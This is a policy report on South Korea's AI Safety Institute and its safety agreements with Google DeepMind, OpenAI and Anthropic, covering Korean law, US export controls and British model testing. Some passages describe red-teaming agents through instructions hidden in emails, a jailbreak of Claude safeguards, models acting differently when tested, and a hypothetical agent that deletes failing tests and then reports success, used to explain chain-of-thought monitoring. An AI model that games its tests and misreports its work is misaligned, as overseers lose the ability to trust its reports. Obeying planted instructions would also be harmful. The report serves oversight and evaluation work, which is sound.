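In October 2026 the institute held its first joint technical workshop with Japan's institute. About 30 researchers and engineers attended on 8 and 9 October, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a Japanese news site. The Japanese side presented a project to build safety benchmarks for AI in Japanese, and the Korean side presented its multimodal red-teaming, which means attacking a model through images or sound as well as text. They also discussed how to test models across languages and cultures.

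The institutes announced no signed document or joint project. But Japan and Korea have the same problem with models that companies develop and test mainly in English, and Japan's institute has signed its own memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two institutes compared how the same model behaves in Japanese and Korean, they would have a stronger case to make to a developer than either has alone.

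Kim also wants Korea to offer to evaluate American and Chinese models if the two countries ever need a third country to do it. His reasoning is that neither would let the other inspect its most important systems, but both might accept a neutral tester. He mentioned the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for international control of AI. In August 2026 he told British officials, who coordinate the international network, that Korea would take an active part in joint evaluations by the national institutes.

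Kim himself called the third-country role a hope and a premature scenario (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*). He said Korea would first need frontier AI technology and better evaluation skills. It would also need the trust of both sides, and China may not regard an American military ally as neutral. No American developer is currently known to give the institute models before release, so a Chinese developer seems unlikely to do so.

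For that reason, the agreement with Google DeepMind could matter to Korea beyond Google's own models. Completing a joint evaluation with a leading developer would give the institute evidence of its competence to show others. Park Ji-hwan, who heads the Korean AI company ThinkforBL, made a similar point to Kim, arguing that Korea will gain influence over international standards by testing them in real workplaces and reporting where they fail.

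### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, the institute's legal basis, in December 2024, a month after the institute opened. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It calls on the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" a safety institute for research on AI risks and for cooperation, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's official English list of articles (2026), Article 12 covers the institute and Article 32 covers the duty to ensure AI safety. Companies have this duty, and they report to the minister, not the institute.

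Article 32 applies to an AI system only if its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it risks a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would take about twelve days at full speed to reach that computing threshold.

A company whose system meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. These duties resemble what Google promised at the Seoul summit in 2024, except that the minister is now entitled to the results.

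The AI Basic Act can apply to Google because it covers foreign companies that serve Korean users. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, advises American firms to check whether they are covered before they launch a product in Korea. Large foreign AI companies without an office in the country must also appoint a Korean representative. Google already has offices in Seoul, so the ministry has a local contact either way.

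It is less clear whether Google has a model that meets the conditions. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that when the law took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met them. But in September 2025 The Asia Business Daily had reported that the ministry expected models above the computing threshold soon. Google has released the Gemini 4 models since then, and at least some of them may well be above it. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this because developers seldom publish how much computing they used. Even if a model is above the threshold, the ministry would still have to decide that it met the third condition, the risk of broad and serious harm.

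ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that Korea should drop the computing threshold because computing is a poor predictor of risk. It would instead give the institute legal authority to evaluate models after release. The objection has some force, since a smaller model with good training can be more dangerous than a larger one. But a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, and learns about dangerous abilities only afterwards. A threshold is therefore useful for deciding which developers to ask about their models, provided that someone then tests those models. The government sets the threshold by decree, so it could change the figure without a new law.

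### Incident reports, penalties and the grace period

In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a notice that would fill in the details of Article 32. Under the draft, a company would have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It would have to describe its immediate response within seven days of that first report, and the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a repeat within fifteen days.

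BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026) asked the ministry to postpone the notice. BSA is a software industry lobby whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google. It pointed out that the ministry had launched a working group in March to reconsider the Act, including Article 32, and that companies might have to build procedures for rules that would soon change. BSA also complained that the draft defines an incident too vaguely, and warned that companies might therefore assess fewer risks to avoid having to report them.

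BSA has an interest in lighter rules, but its warning about vague definitions is sensible. If minor errors count as incidents, officials will receive many trivial reports and could miss a serious one. The 24-hour deadline seems easier to defend, because the first report only has to include the fact that an incident happened.

The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, according to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*. A fine that size is negligible for Google. An order to suspend a service would hurt more, because Google would lose customers and be embarrassed in a country where it is opening an AI campus.

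The ministry will generally not open investigations or impose fines during a grace period of at least one year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The grace period runs until at least January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it.

### What the ministry could demand without the agreement

If a Gemini model meets the three conditions, the ministry is entitled to the results of Google's risk assessment and a description of how it manages the risks. Once the notice is final, the ministry could also expect prompt reports of serious incidents. After the grace period, it could investigate a suspected violation and issue an order. None of this depends on the memorandum or on Google's voluntary cooperation, but cooperation will help because the fine is a weak deterrent.

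The ministry apparently cannot demand access to a model for testing before its release. Money Today found that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for this, and the ministry did not answer when the newspaper asked whether it would create one. The law also gives the institute no obvious way to obtain a version of a model without safeguards, or to make Google's engineers explain how they designed a test.

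The April agreement and the law could complement each other. Under the law, the ministry may receive a document in which Google concludes that a risk is acceptable. The agreement could let Korean researchers ask the people who wrote the document how they reached that conclusion, and try part of the test themselves, which would help because a risk assessment is hard to judge without some experience of doing one.

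However, the ministry is Google's partner in a large science programme and would also issue any order against it. Officials who want researcher exchanges and a successful AI campus may hesitate to investigate the company. Google may also speak less freely in joint research if it thinks its answers could be used against it. The two sides could reduce this second problem by agreeing in advance what information the ministry may use for enforcement.

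### Should the institute be independent?

Lee Jeong-heon wants the National Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent, with its own budget and control over hiring. He argues that its place under ETRI makes it harder to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently. The government does not appear to have answered him publicly.

His argument about recruitment seems right. People who can test a frontier model for hacking ability can find well-paid work elsewhere, and a unit of a larger research institute must follow that institute's pay and hiring rules. His argument about independence is also reasonable, because the ministry has a stake in Korean models and an independent institute would find it easier to publish a bad score for one of them.

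But independence alone would not fix much. The British institute, which Kim considers the best in the world at evaluation, is part of the government, as 김 noted in an October comparison of the two institutes. Britain gave it money, technical staff and computers. A Korean institute with full legal independence and 8.9 billion won a year would still have only a handful of testers, and might have to spend some of its budget on administration that ETRI now provides. If the National Assembly has to choose, a larger budget would probably help the work with Google sooner than independence would. A legal right to evaluate models, as ITIF proposes, could help more than either, especially if it also covered models before release.

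### What six testers can do with Google

The institute can take on the research on safety frameworks now. That work requires careful readers and access to Google's staff, but hardly any computing. The six evaluators need not spend time on it, because the institute has a separate office for policy and external cooperation. In July 2026 that office published *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI)모델 실천강령 안내서*, a Korean guide to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes a chapter on safety and security for the models with the greatest risks. 최, 송 and two colleagues wrote the guide, and two of the four are trainee researchers. The guide is a good start, but it mainly translates and explains, so it demonstrates knowledge of the subject more than an ability to find faults in a company's thresholds.

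The institute could also do basic research on safeguards in Korean. If it wrote 500 harmful requests in both Korean and English and ran each version five times, it would get 5,000 answers, which another model could grade. Checking a tenth of the grades by hand, at a minute each, would take about a working day. Writing good requests would take much longer, but the institute already has Korean test data and took part in the international network's multilingual exercise. Its work on images and sound would let it try attacks that a text-only test misses. It would still need Google's help to explain why a safeguard failed.

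Talks on testing methods should be manageable too, and the Korean side can draw on the Singapore study. Running long agent tests is harder. Fifty tasks with ten attempts each would produce 500 records, some covering hours of actions, and someone has to work out what the agent was doing in the interesting ones. Six people could do this for one model if they dropped most of their other work, but not for each of the four models that Google released in seven weeks this autumn.

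Hacking tests are harder still. The British institute's simulated company network, which Money Today described, has 32 stages and would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. Building and maintaining something similar would need a team, and the Korean institute has other risks to cover. Biological weapons tests would require specialists in a different field. Kim's plan to rely on outside companies could help, but Google might refuse to give contractors access to a sensitive model.

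For these reasons, the institute would do better to propose one thorough project than to try to cover everything in Google's framework. The safety of agents that work in Korean would be a good choice, because few testers abroad can test this well, the institute has relevant experience, and the work can begin with a released model.

More Korean funding cannot guarantee access to models before release, but more staff would make the request more credible, since Google will not want to delay a product while six people work through a queue. Testing a model without its safeguards also requires secure premises. Kim has asked the government to build a facility cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could test their AI and an accident could not spread. If the government builds it, the institute could also offer it to Google as a safe place to test models that Google would otherwise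 want to keep in its own buildings.

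## Korea's June 2026 safety agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

Just over seven weeks after the April signing, Korea reached safety agreements with two of Google's main competitors in a single week. OpenAI signed with the AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic with the science ministry. Neither company is known to have promised Korean testers an unreleased model. Unlike the April agreement, the Anthropic agreement names things to test. When Anthropic signed, American export controls barred Koreans from using its two newest models.

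### OpenAI's agreement with the institute

OpenAI and the ministry signed a general memorandum in October 2025. To add safety to their cooperation, the ministry asked OpenAI in spring 2026 to work with the institute on safety assessments and joint research. OpenAI agreed to consider the request when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, met the second vice minister in Seoul on 26 May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*.

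Three weeks later, Kim Myung-joo and OpenAI's head of policy for Asia-Pacific signed a memorandum at ETRI's Seoul office. 김 dates the signing to 17 June, but MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026) had summarized the ministry's statement on the 16th.

The two sides will share methods and benchmarks in high-risk fields, probably including finance, medicine, security and public services, where 김 says powerful models and agents are spreading. The institute and OpenAI will also exchange technical information to develop tests that suit the Korean language and society. Translating existing tests would not be enough. An English test of financial advice, for example, would have no questions about jeonse, the Korean arrangement in which a tenant pays a very large deposit instead of rent and can lose it to a dishonest landlord.

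The reported terms do not include the joint research that the ministry had asked for. The two sides may still agree to it, because they left projects and dates to later talks, but they do not seem to have announced either since. OpenAI does not appear to have published a post about the agreement.

The ministry stressed that Korea's institute was the fourth to sign with OpenAI, after those of the United States, Britain and Japan, but the four countries get very different things. Money Today reported in August that the British institute received OpenAI's latest model before its release and had it attack a simulated company network, where it succeeded in two of ten attempts. Korea's memorandum covers knowledge about how to run such tests but not early access to models.

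### Anthropic's agreement with the ministry

The Anthropic agreement goes back to a conversation between Bae Kyung-hoon and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at an AI summit in India in February. Officials followed it up in Seoul on 11 May, after Anthropic had introduced Mythos. The Korean side brought its intelligence service, financial regulator and internet security agency as well as the AI Safety Institute. DigitalToday reported that they asked Anthropic to tell Korea about software vulnerabilities before disclosing them publicly. The request was sensible, because early notice of a flaw that a model finds in widely used software gives those who receive it time to protect themselves before public disclosure alerts attackers.

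The ministry announced the memorandum on 18 June. According to 김, the institute and Anthropic will jointly develop ways to verify the safety of models and autonomous agents. They will assess safety and the risk of misuse in Korean, and red-team agents. The ministry and Anthropic will study how AI changes cyberattack and defence, look for vulnerabilities in areas including the financial sector, and quickly share threat information.

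Anthropic (2026) confirmed part of this in a post about its new Seoul office, adding the memorandum to the post a day later. The post mentions "evaluating model safety in the Korean language" with the institute and exchanging information on cyber threats, but not the red-teaming of agents or the financial sector. It is still more concrete than Google DeepMind's "research and best practices", because staff can finish an evaluation in Korean and outsiders can later ask to see it.

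Red-teaming agents is the hardest task on the list and would take the institute beyond its best-known work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) covers the joint test with Singapore, which studied leaks that occur when users make ordinary requests. A red team would add an attacker, such as someone who hides an instruction in an email that the agent will read, so testers would have to invent good attacks as well as realistic tasks. Anthropic could help a great deal because it monitors its models for misuse and presumably knows which tricks people try.

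Results from an international exercise on agent safety in several languages suggest that this work should come first. UK AISI reported that models passed about 40 per cent of tests in English, slightly more than in other languages overall, though in some cases the English results were no better or were worse. The two models' best pass rates in any language were about 57 and 35 per cent. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the best rates were around 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and fairly small sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, the drop from conversation to agents was much larger than the differences between languages, so a Korean version of a chatbot test would miss most of the problem.

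Anthropic also promised access to Claude, its AI model, for up to 60 researchers affiliated with the National AI Research Lab, a consortium of Korean universities. They can use it for work on safety and model evaluation, among other things. The offer is separate from the memorandum, and Anthropic does not describe it as early access. But the institute has so few evaluators that even a few academics who chose to work on safety tests would help.

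### Access through Korea's internet security agency

Both companies had agreed to give Korean government staff powerful models for a different purpose. The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which helps protect Korean networks, was to use them to find and fix security flaws.

OpenAI made its offer through Government Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives participating governments OpenAI's latest high-performance models. In late May, Kwon said OpenAI was "pretty close to finalizing access for Korean government personnel", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *OpenAI to expand Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to Korea*. The ministry was using this partnership to build ties between OpenAI and the AI Safety Institute.

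Anthropic made its offer through Project Glasswing, in which vetted organisations use Mythos to find software flaws. On 3 June Reuters reported that the ministry had confirmed that KISA had joined, alongside major Korean companies, reportedly including Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom.

KISA's staff would use Mythos to find vulnerabilities in Korean software. The institute's staff would test how much the same model could help criminals, whether its safeguards would stop them, and whether it behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. KISA would also learn something about how useful the model could be to criminals, and could share that with the institute if its terms of access allow. Neither programme is known to give the institute a say in whether a model is safe to release.

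### The American export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos was for Glasswing partners and had fewer. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained later that month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

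Export controls require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, and showing technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

There are two accounts of the reason. One concerns a report by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic answered that weaker models, including some from competitors, could do the same. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but it says CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

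The other account involves Korea. The US government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then said it had added about 50 more but took several days to name them. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* cites a Washington Post report that officials began reviewing export controls during the delay and found on the list a Korean telecom company they suspected of links to China. Tom's Hardware, citing Wired, identified it as SK Telecom. The White House had asked Anthropic to remove the company, and Anthropic had done so at once, before anyone threatened export controls. The worry was about SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, which has large interests in Chinese semiconductors, though SK Telecom itself has only seven employees in China.

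Both accounts may be true. The second should concern the institute more, because Kim wants specialist companies to take over some of its evaluations. If Washington objects to a Korean company using Mythos, it could also object to one testing unreleased models as a contractor.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The US government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the export controls on 30 June. Fable became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic no longer needs a licence to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). At the end of June, Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. There appears to be no public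 record of when KISA regained access.

### What the controls meant for Korean testers

The immediate loss was small. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so the institute could have begun Korean-language tests on an older one, such as Claude Opus 4.8. It could not test Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, but neither could anyone else outside Anthropic and, presumably, the US government. The institute is not known to have had access to Mythos. SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* reported that KISA did have access but had not yet put the model to practical use when the order came.

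The timing was still awkward, because Anthropic signed an agreement to evaluate its models with Koreans in a week when it could not legally show them its best one. A memorandum cannot override a licensing rule. Being an ally did not exempt South Korea, since the ban extended to cyber defenders from partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out. Washington could presumably restrict Google's models in the same way. It has already asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

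Other institutes were worried too. According to Kim, quoted in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026), delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant information from the US government before it takes such steps. Kim also feared that tighter American and Chinese controls would put countries outside the leading group at a disadvantage. Advance notice would be easy for the US government to give and would let a tester finish or save its work, but it would not restore access.

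A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This addresses the right problem, because only the US government can promise not to block a model. It is less clear what Korea could offer in return. Good tests of agents in Korean might be useful to the US government, but probably not useful enough for it to give up a blocking power it used as recently as this summer.

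Even without export controls, a company can decide not to share a model. Anthropic had given British and American testers access to its systems at various stages of development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The British institute also helped attack Fable's safeguards before the June launch. Yet Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, while comparable American organisations did get it, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not publicly explain why.

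It now looks premature to call this the start of a protectionist turn by American companies, as some commentators did. Around the same time, OpenAI gave the British institute GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that it later tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2. Still, if a company can skip the best-equipped foreign tester for one launch without giving a reason, Korea should not expect a general promise of cooperation to get it a model on time.

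### The agreements with Japan's institute

Japan's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with both companies before Korea did. Its agreement with Anthropic, signed on 29 October 2025, covers the exchange of information and best practices on how companies evaluate the abilities, limits and risks of their models, according to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). Its agreement with OpenAI, signed on 29 May 2026, aims to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, mainly through an exchange of views, according to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026). Neither summary mentions model access or joint testing. Korea's agreement with OpenAI resembles the Japanese one signed 19 days earlier, which suggests that OpenAI offers other governments a fairly standard text, though Korea added tests suited to its own language and society. Korea clearly got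 more from Anthropic than Japan had, perhaps because fear of Mythos had by then made both sides keener on practical work.

### Comparison with the April agreement

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 27 April | 17 June | Announced 18 June |
| Korean signatory | Science ministry | AI Safety Institute | Science ministry |
| Main safety tasks | Joint research on safety frameworks and safeguards | Sharing methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields | Evaluating models and agents, work on cyber threats |
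| Testing | Talks on methods | Sharing of methods | Safety tests in Korean, red-teaming of agents |
| Meetings | Quarterly by video, yearly in person | Working-level talks to settle details | None reported |
| Pre-release access | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Because the institute signed the OpenAI agreement itself, its researchers have a direct contact at the company and a clear right to propose projects. Under the Google DeepMind agreement, they depend on the ministry to involve them. The ministry is a better signatory for Anthropic's security work, which involves banks and other agencies that the institute has no authority over.

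Anthropic's agreement is the most specific about testing. Google DeepMind's goes further on research, since neither June agreement is reported to include work on a company's safety framework. Google DeepMind's is also the only one with regular meetings. These could matter more than a longer list of tasks, because without fixed meetings nobody has to explain a delay. As of early December 2026, no evaluation or other joint result from either June agreement appears to have been published.

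The institute could use the three agreements together by writing one set of agent tasks in Korean and running it on released models from all three companies. Most of the effort goes into writing the tasks, so testing the second and third models would take much less work than testing the first. Each company would also have a reason to help fix its failures if it knew that the institute was testing its competitors in the same way. None of the companies would have to hand over an unreleased model. The institute could propose this to Google on the quarterly call due in late January.

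## Google DeepMind's agreement with the UK AI Security Institute

Google DeepMind had already promised Britain more than any of the three companies is known to have promised Korea. On 11 December 2025, four and a half months before the Seoul signing, the company and the British government announced two memorandums. One is a broad agreement that includes "priority technical access" to Google's frontier models for the UK AI Security Institute. The other covers joint research with the institute. Hassabis signed both the broad British agreement and the Korean one, so the differences between them probably reflect what each government could offer more than the company's general attitude to testing.

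### The safety wording of the wider agreement

The UK government published the full text of the broad agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). The parties are the technology secretary, then Liz Kendall, and Google LLC, which has its address in California. The agreement runs for 36 months, until about December 2028.

Like the Korean agreement, Google DeepMind's partnership with the UK government mostly covers subjects other than AI safety. Google will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments, try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum, and help to launch automated laboratories. British scientists get priority access to its science tools. The headline of *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025) described the partnership as focused on science and clean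 energy.

In the third section, on safety, Google DeepMind agrees to deepen its work with the institute through "enhanced technical information exchange" on what frontier models can do and how they affect the world. The topics include "indicators of accelerating AI progress", economic effects and new security risks. The two sides will also do joint research on making AI safe and secure and on helping society cope with its risks. As part of that work, the company will give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The company will also explore with the government how AI could strengthen national cyber defences.

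The promise of access is the most valuable part, but it is vague. The memorandum does not specify whether the institute gets access to models before release or without their safeguards. "Priority" could mean that British testers get a model before the public does, before other outside testers do, or just without waiting for computing time. The memorandum also promises British scientists "priority access" to AlphaEvolve and WeatherNext, where the phrase is unrelated to safety testing. The access the institute receives therefore depends on how the memorandum is applied. Still, no account of the Korean agreement contains anything as specific as this promise.

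The exchange on accelerating progress may also matter a great deal. A developer can tell how much of its research is automated long before outsiders can. If Google reported, for example, that its models had begun to run most of its experiments, the British government would have some warning that more capable models might arrive sooner than expected. Korea is not known to have asked for such information, which it could use without extra testers.

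The memorandum is voluntary, not legally binding and creates no financial commitments. It also says that taking part will neither help nor hurt Google when it competes for government contracts. This matters because the British government would be examining the models of a company that wants to sell it Gemini. Such a clause cannot remove the conflict of interest, but officials can cite it if a colleague suggests going easy on a supplier. Korea's science ministry has a similar conflict, as both Google's partner and its potential regulator, and Korea could add a similar clause without giving anything up.

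### The research memorandum

The institute and Google DeepMind each described the research memorandum in a short post, but neither post reproduces the text. The institute's post mentions sharing data and ideas. Google DeepMind's post, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), also lists access to the company's proprietary models. The institute may have left models out because its testing work already covered them. In both posts, the organisations promise joint publications and closer work between their teams.

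According to Isaac and Larter, who wrote for the company, Google DeepMind has worked with the institute since November 2023 to test the company's most capable models. The memorandum broadened that work to include more basic research. Korea is instead starting with research and talks in the hope that access to models will follow. This may be harder, because joint testing gives both sides a definite task with a deadline and lets the company find out whether the institute's staff are competent and can keep information confidential.

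**Monitoring written reasoning.** Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second model can read those steps for signs of trouble. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests, and the agent writes in its reasoning that it will delete the failing tests instead. In its final message, the agent might report only that all tests now pass. Someone who read the reasoning would catch the problem without having to understand the billions of numbers inside the model.

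A model's written reasoning can omit some of what led to its answer, so innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence than suspicious reasoning. Google DeepMind and the institute had already worked on this with OpenAI, Anthropic and others in the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose subtitle calls monitoring this reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity". Such research needs the company's help because developers often show customers only a summary of the reasoning. Korean researchers with an ordinary account could test whether a safeguard works, but they would struggle to study how the model reached its decision.

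The researchers plan to study AI's effect on the economy by simulating tasks from real jobs in different settings. Experts will check that the tasks are realistic and score the results, and the researchers will then sort the tasks by features such as complexity. In an insurance office, for example, a model might have to read a claim, compare it with the policy and draft a decision. If it handles simple claims well and disputed ones badly, the researchers learn that work on simple claims is likely to change first.

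Predicting effects on jobs from task scores is difficult. An insurer whose staff process claims twice as fast could dismiss half of them, or settle claims sooner and keep everyone, and task scores alone are not enough to predict which it will do. The scores would still help a government plan training and benefits, and would be a better basis for planning than developers' own predictions.

**Social and emotional effects.** Only Google DeepMind's post lists this area. It concerns "socioaffective misalignment", where a model follows its instructions correctly but behaves in ways that are bad for the user. A lonely user might ask a chatbot for company every evening and gradually stop seeing friends. No single message would be harmful, so a filter that checks messages one at a time would miss the problem. The institute's own post lists two areas but calls them "initial", so the posts do not really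 conflict.

These areas don't include research on Google's safety framework, the first item on Korea's list. The April agreement appears to go further here than the British research memorandum, although British testers can presumably ask about the framework when they discuss their results with the company.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* came out before the memorandum, so it is better evidence of why the two sides wanted to work together than of what the agreement has produced. Joint papers published after December 2025 are a better measure of the agreement's results. They would also be the easiest results for outsiders to check, because a company may have good reasons to keep the details of a safety test private.

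### Which Gemini models the institute tested, and when

The AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The two posts about the research memorandum confirm that these systems included Google's models, but give no dates for particular models. Some of the testing may have taken place after the models were released.

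In its November 2025 launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google wrote that it had given the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies early access to the model. Google did not say in the post how long the access lasted or whether the testers had a version without safeguards. Isaac and Larter add that three outside organisations, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, also tested the model. Access to an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, led to a public dispute over Google's Seoul promises.

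The available accounts establish only that the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October 2026. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that day that Britain was evaluating the latest models with the US government and developers including Google. ZDNet Korea, citing Reuters, reported that British researchers were testing the risks and safeguards of models including Argon, but did not report when they had received Argon.

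Google had launched Argon twelve days earlier. The company first gave it to a select group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. The institute's tests may therefore have begun before the launch, or after it but before the public could use the model. If they began after the launch, the institute could no longer influence who got Argon first, but it could still influence the wider release.

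Korea's AI Safety Institute could make use of a staged release like this one. Google may be reluctant to delay a launch for a Korean tester, but a limited release already includes a waiting period, so a few weeks of Korean-language tests then would be a small burden on the company. The Fairwind Program also shows that Google will let outsiders use a powerful model without guardrails if it trusts them enough.

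Google DeepMind's chapters on misuse have sections on independent testing, but its assessment of whether Argon has reached the critical levels for loss of control does not. Outside testers may have looked at that risk elsewhere in their work. An outside check would be most useful for loss of control, because the company has to judge whether its own staff can still control its own model.

In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the institute to Britain's factory inspectorate. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state created inspectors to enforce them. At first, four inspectors covered thousands of mills. Korea, which has a new AI law and six technical evaluators, arguably resembles the Britain of 1833 more than Britain does today.

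### The White House interrupts the arrangement

Argon came out during a few weeks in which the US government changed its position on giving the institute early access to American models. On 25 September, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), reported that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared them with partners. By 11 October, American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph.

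It is unclear whether the request ever applied to Google. The September report names OpenAI and Anthropic, but *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which also relies on the Telegraph, includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could see again. If that is correct, Google may have been unable to share Argon in the days before its launch, regardless of what it had promised Britain. The institute could also have received the model before the request.

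The reports also disagree about how strong the request was. Reuters writes that the White House asked, while Butcher writes that it gave an order. Butcher also writes that the White House's intervention prompted Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1, which the company released in September without first giving it to the institute. That explanation is more convincing than the idea that Anthropic changed its mind, since the company later gave the institute a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

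This episode should worry Korea more than the vague wording of any memorandum. Britain had a published agreement, a much larger institute and a long record of joint testing, but its access still depended on Washington. Butcher reports that Britain regained access after Narayan lobbied privately. Google DeepMind's London headquarters would not have helped much, because the memorandum is with an American company and the Seoul commitments also treat the United States as Google's home government.

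Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair, nevertheless thinks Britain's relationship with Washington is an advantage. He told a BBC podcast that the US government might accept British safety standards more readily than European Union ones, ZDNet Korea reported. Microsoft signed an agreement with the institute in May 2026 to research its frontier models' dangerous abilities and safeguards. Smith may be right, since the White House reversed its decision within weeks. Korea would need a minister who could get a similar result, and probably the secure premises Kim has asked for, because the American objection was about security.

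### What a test without safeguards can reveal

The AI Security Institute's report of 1 December 2026 on two OpenAI models, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, is a good example of what a government can learn from deep access. It describes a test of whether a model could find its own way into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and carry out the attack without human help.

The institute did not plant a weakness for the attacker to find, as designers of such exercises often do. The network's designers had considered how attackers were likely to behave, and reviewers had checked the design's security. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so refusals would not hide what the models could do. The institute ran an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same network for comparison.

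GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even with only 12 runs, a model that normally succeeded three times in four would have only about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute's blog post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, gives a median cost of $168. At that price, a dozen runs would cost roughly $2,000, which even the Korean institute could afford. The main expense is employing people who can build a realistic network and work out afterwards what the model did.

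The simulation had no security team to notice the attack, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Both made the task easier than breaking into a well-defended company. But the older model presumably had the same advantages and still failed every run, so they cannot explain the difference between the models. The result does not measure what customers can do with the public version, because that version has its safeguards on.

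The institute published its report after OpenAI had released both Astra models, too late to affect their launch, but the report could still help people who defend networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). A Korean institute with similar access could warn Korean banks and hospitals in the same way, based on tests on a network that resembles theirs.

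### Google's agreement with Singapore

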